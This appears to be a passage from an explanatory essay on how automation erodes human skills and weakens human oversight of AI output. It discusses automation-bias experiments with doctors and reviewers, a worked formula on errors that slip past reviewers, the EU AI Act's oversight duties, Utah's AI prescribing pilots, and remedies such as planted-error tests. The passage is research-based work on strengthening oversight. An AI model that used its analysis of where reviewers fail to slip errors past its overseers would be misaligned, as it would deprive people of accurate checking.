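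Only the first of these is clearly a cost of forgetting. The total was under 3% of the refurbishment programme's estimated cost of $2.6 billion in 2007.

GAO blames management at least as much as lost knowledge. It notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the final delay, and that the head of the warhead programme had no authority over the plant's construction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using the episode as an argument for new weapons and facilities, wrote that poor planning may have mattered more than the lack of trained workers. This criticism is fair, but the two causes are hard to separate. NNSA needed a careful schedule because it no longer knew how to make the material, and an agency with experienced staff could have coped better with a late plant.

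NNSA did recover the skill. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced, it said it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better. Relearning took about two and a half years from the opening of the new plant to the first finished warhead, and NNSA had a pilot plant, national laboratories and a large budget, which a small trade would not have.

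Fogbank is the only case here in which an activity had stopped completely, but no machine took it over. Production ended because the government didn't need any more of the material at the time. We also can't tell from one case how often societies lose skills, because people mostly write about the lost skills that someone later needed. Secrecy probably made the loss worse, since outsiders couldn't keep up the knowledge as hobbyists have done with wireless telegraphy.

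### Skills that nobody will need

Many skills can be lost without harm. Few people today could wash a family's clothes with a scrubboard and a pot of water heated on the stove, and hardly anyone would be better off for learning how. When a process becomes obsolete, knowing how to do it usually stops being useful. A measured decline in a skill is therefore not evidence of harm unless someone will need the skill again.

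People may need a lost skill again because demand returns, as with Fogbank, or because the machine fails, as in Casner and colleagues' simulator study. A colonoscopist needs it whenever the AI is switched off. If the AI always worked and every clinic had it, a drop in unaided detection would matter less than the detection rate doctor and AI achieve together, though the doctor would still have to steer the camera and examine whatever it shows.

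The hardest cases are skills that people use as part of another skill. Someone who no longer writes code may not miss writing it, but they need to be able to find errors to check code that an AI has written. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group was weakest at finding errors. Removing the routine part of a job can therefore make people worse at the part that remains.

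## Human oversight of work that people no longer do

When a machine takes over an activity, the organisation that runs it usually asks people to check the output. Many researchers worry that those people will gradually become unable to do so. They argue that checkers need skill in the work to notice errors, and that people gain and keep this skill by doing the work themselves. On this view, oversight weakens as the people who learned the work by hand fall out of practice or retire.

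Each of these premises has exceptions. Even where all of them hold, fewer errors may go uncaught than before, because the machine may improve faster than its human checkers lose skill.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about operators of industrial plants who had to monitor the automatic controls and take over when they failed. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, the experienced operator becomes something like a beginner again. Operators also have to take over only when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

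Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge thought people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills their staff had learned as manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't look out for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers also install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

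Operators can therefore fail because they have lost the skill, because their attention has lapsed or because they defer to the machine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats these as different problems. The difference matters because practice may do little for someone who has the skill but trusts the machine too much.

### Skilled people who miss errors

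The best evidence that skill helps comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
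|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to reject a wrong AI suggestion, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. They read mammograms for a living, so lost skill can't explain their errors.

Doctors with special training in AI also followed wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given flawed recommendations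 scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference arose in the three flawed cases, they scored about 23 percentage points lower on those. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

People may also notice an error and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

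AI help can make people do worse than they would without it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did worse with this help than without it on examples the AI had got wrong.

All these people still practised the work they were checking, so oversight of AI can be weak before anyone has lost any skill. Keeping people in practice would therefore solve only part of the problem.

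### Whether checkers must do the work

Recent practice seems to help people keep a skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well a pilot flew a precision approach by hand. This is a correlation, and keener pilots may fly more, but it agrees with the experiments on skill decay.

People can practise a skill without doing productive work. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught some specific skills better than traditional training on the wards. An organisation could therefore automate an activity completely and still train people in it. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

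Some work can be checked with little of the skill needed to do it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. Checkers are most likely to need to know the work themselves when errors don't show in the finished product and no separate test exists, as with a fluent but wrong translation of a contract.

Software falls between these cases because programmers can run tests. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests and treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent also produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. In the AI chains that Demirer and colleagues model, the person checks only the last step.

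### When better machines outweigh weaker checkers

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 20 errors lets 4 through, and one who catches 50% lets 10 through. The number that get through is

outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the share of errors missed rises from 20% to 50%. The AI's error rate then has to fall from 2% to 0.8%, two-fifths of its old level, for the rate of uncaught errors to stay the same.

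| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Get past a reviewer who catches 80% | Get past one who catches 50% | Get through with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An AI that makes a fifth as many errors as its predecessor is as safe with no reviewer as its predecessor was with a reviewer who caught 80% of errors. A fivefold improvement is plausible for many tasks, so weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean worse results. But the better the original reviewers were, the more the AI must improve. If reviewers used to catch 99% of errors and now catch 50%, the AI's error rate has to fall to a fiftieth of its old level to keep results as good.

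The formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent, but a better machine can lower its reviewers' catch rate even if they lose no skill. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, and reviewers who expect few errors may look less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of expectations on reviewers that appear to have been AI models, using briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, all 40 looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. Research on visual search has found that people also miss more targets when targets are rare.

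False alarms also become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. If reviewers performed like the *EduPanel* experts on 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, they would flag about 9 of the errors and 98 correct outputs. With only 2 errors, they would flag about 1 error and 100 correct outputs. When objections are wrong that often, reviewers have good reason to stop raising them and the organisation to stop listening.

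The number of errors that get through also depends on how much a firm produces. If cheap AI leads a firm to produce ten times as much at the same error and catch rates, ten times as many errors get through.

Average results can also hide what happens when a machine stops working. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes goes out of service. Practice costs money, and the organisation chooses how much to pay for. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while it works, so the organisation keeps less of it:

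| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In a simulation of a long period that includes interruptions, an organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. During the interruptions alone, it misses more with the best checker, 41.3% against 23.0%. These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting.

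The managers in the model foresee all of this and bear the full cost of every error, so the small reserve of skill they keep isn't a mistake. Whether it is acceptable depends on what else the organisation can do when the checker fails. If the work can wait until the checker is running again, the organisation may need no reserve.

### Elevators, sextants and hand-flying

Elevators show that oversight can continue in a different form after people stop doing an activity. Elevator operators, an occupation that has disappeared from the census, used to stop the car level with the floor and check that the doors were closed. Today an interlock keeps the car from moving with a door open, and a speed governor triggers mechanical brakes if the car descends too fast. Safety codes require such devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first elevator code in 1921, while the number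 of operators was still growing. Inspectors periodically test the equipment without needing to know how to operate a manual car.

Inspecting elevators takes skill, but people still do this work, so inspectors stay in practice. The arrangement works partly because engineers know the main ways elevators fail, and because a stopped elevator is usually safe. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She contrasted this with an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine has to keep under control.

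Ship navigation is closer to the aircraft case. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s. It brought back brief lessons in 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the wider Navy ended all such training in 2006, restored it for ship navigators in 2011 and then planned to extend it to enlisted sailors.

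The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation because its ships had no backup for satellite navigation. News reports emphasised cyber-attacks, but Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* describes electrical failures, ageing systems and satellite malfunctions as likelier causes of an outage. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a Navy ship had run aground within the previous decade partly because of problems with its electronic navigation.

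The Navy could restart the training fairly easily because the skill had never died out. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that yachtsmen still bought sextants as a backup, and that a few thousand were sold each year. It also reports that a skilled navigator may fix a position to within 1.5 miles, which is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour. It's less clear how many officers could do this years after a few brief lessons, because people quickly forget what they don't practise.

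In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Gan and Gan report that the agency cited an increase in manual handling errors and said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying skills, and had limited means of finding out how often pilots flew by hand.

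The advice may also have focused on the more durable skill. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble navigating than handling the controls, and a pilot who flies a computer-planned route by hand practises only the handling.

In both cases, organisations with a great deal to lose from a failure chose to pay to keep an old skill in reserve, though in aviation nobody was measuring how much practice took place. Neither case proves that this prevents accidents, because nobody has compared similar fleets with and without such a reserve.

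### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

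For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

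Gan and Gan point out that the Act also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. A firm could therefore comply at first with reviewers who had done the job for twenty years, yet have no plan for their successors.

The duty on awareness of automation bias is also weak, because awareness may not change behaviour much. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had studied how to evaluate AI critically, and wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it deals poorly with bias caused by a system's design and the setting where people use it. The analysis also discusses how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce.

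Ben Green made a broader criticism after surveying 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Green (2022) concluded that people largely can't perform the oversight these policies ask for, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. The AI Act leaves room for better enforcement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer took a course and has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the reviewer would press the button at the right moment.

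### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the American state of Utah allowed the company Nolla Health to let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients. The company's plan, as reported by Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reduces physician review in stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
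| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The two early stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and prevents the company's terms of service from limiting its liability for harm that the AI's output causes. That liability should encourage careful checking. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the checker failed, an organisation that bore all the harm from errors caught 50% of them, while one that bore only 30% of the harm had kept less skill and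 caught 23%.

The safety targets are a weaker test than they look. If 3% of patients had serious reactions, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none among 100 patients. With 500 patients, the same would be true of a 0.6% rate. Serious reactions to common acne creams are probably much rarer than that, which is one reason to start with acne, but the same targets would be too loose for a riskier drug.

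Agreement with physicians is also hard to interpret. If physicians see the AI's prescription before deciding, some of the agreement may be deference. In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations, according to Human Progress. Counting agreement from either physician raises the rate. If the two judged independently, it would be 97% even if each agreed only 83% of the time. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

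The acne pilot can't test the argument about lost skill, because Utah's physicians still treat acne patients themselves. They would start to lose practice only if AI took over most acne prescriptions, and by then the oversight in place would be the monthly sample.

### Comparing the remedies

No study in this field seems to have compared the main remedies directly, so the ratings of evidence here are rough.

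| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Required practice | Long use in aviation and nuclear power, but little measurement of results | Skilled staff doing work that a machine could do |
| Checking a sample | Simple statistics, reliable for common errors | Most individual errors get through |
| Planted errors | Measures detection directly, with little evidence yet that it improves it | Preparing realistic cases and removing them afterwards |
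| AI help in checking | One encouraging trial with doctors and several tests on planted errors | False alarms, and dependence on another machine |

Nuclear power has the strictest practice rules. Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators keep their active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take a yearly operating test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft every 90 days, but this rule doesn't directly measure hand-flying skill.

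Promising to retrain people once a machine fails is cheaper, but their capability keeps falling until the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They must start 37% above the minimum capability to stay above it throughout.

Reviewers can estimate how often a machine makes mistakes by checking a sample of its outputs, but they will catch few of the mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a 10% sample contains two of them on average, so even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 18. Sampling is suitable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Reviewers who check a 10% sample also get only a tenth as much practice as they would from checking everything.

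Planting errors in the work lets an organisation measure how many its reviewers catch. Ordinary work doesn't allow this, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without the automated checker they normally use. They calculate that even a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones would be too imprecise to detect the skill lost in a single period of their example. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate detection, presumably because they are easier to spot than real ones. Bainbridge raised a related objection, that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. An organisation can reduce the risk of distrust by telling reviewers about the planted errors and removing any that they miss.

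Slowing reviewers down may help, but only if it doesn't make the AI's mistakes harder to correct. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating staff to protect their attention, and routines that preserve their skills. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work. A pause before accepting an output is therefore more promising than a long form for rejecting one.

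AI help with checking has the most encouraging recent results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed cases with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both cues, it is unclear which one helped.

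AI checkers working alone vary widely in how many defects they catch and how much sound work they reject. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system whose automatic checks and AI code reviewer stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The AI models tested as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The researchers chose the model that caught the most defects, which also rejected the most sound changes.

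In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93 because they missed different errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would probably also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete paper should contain.
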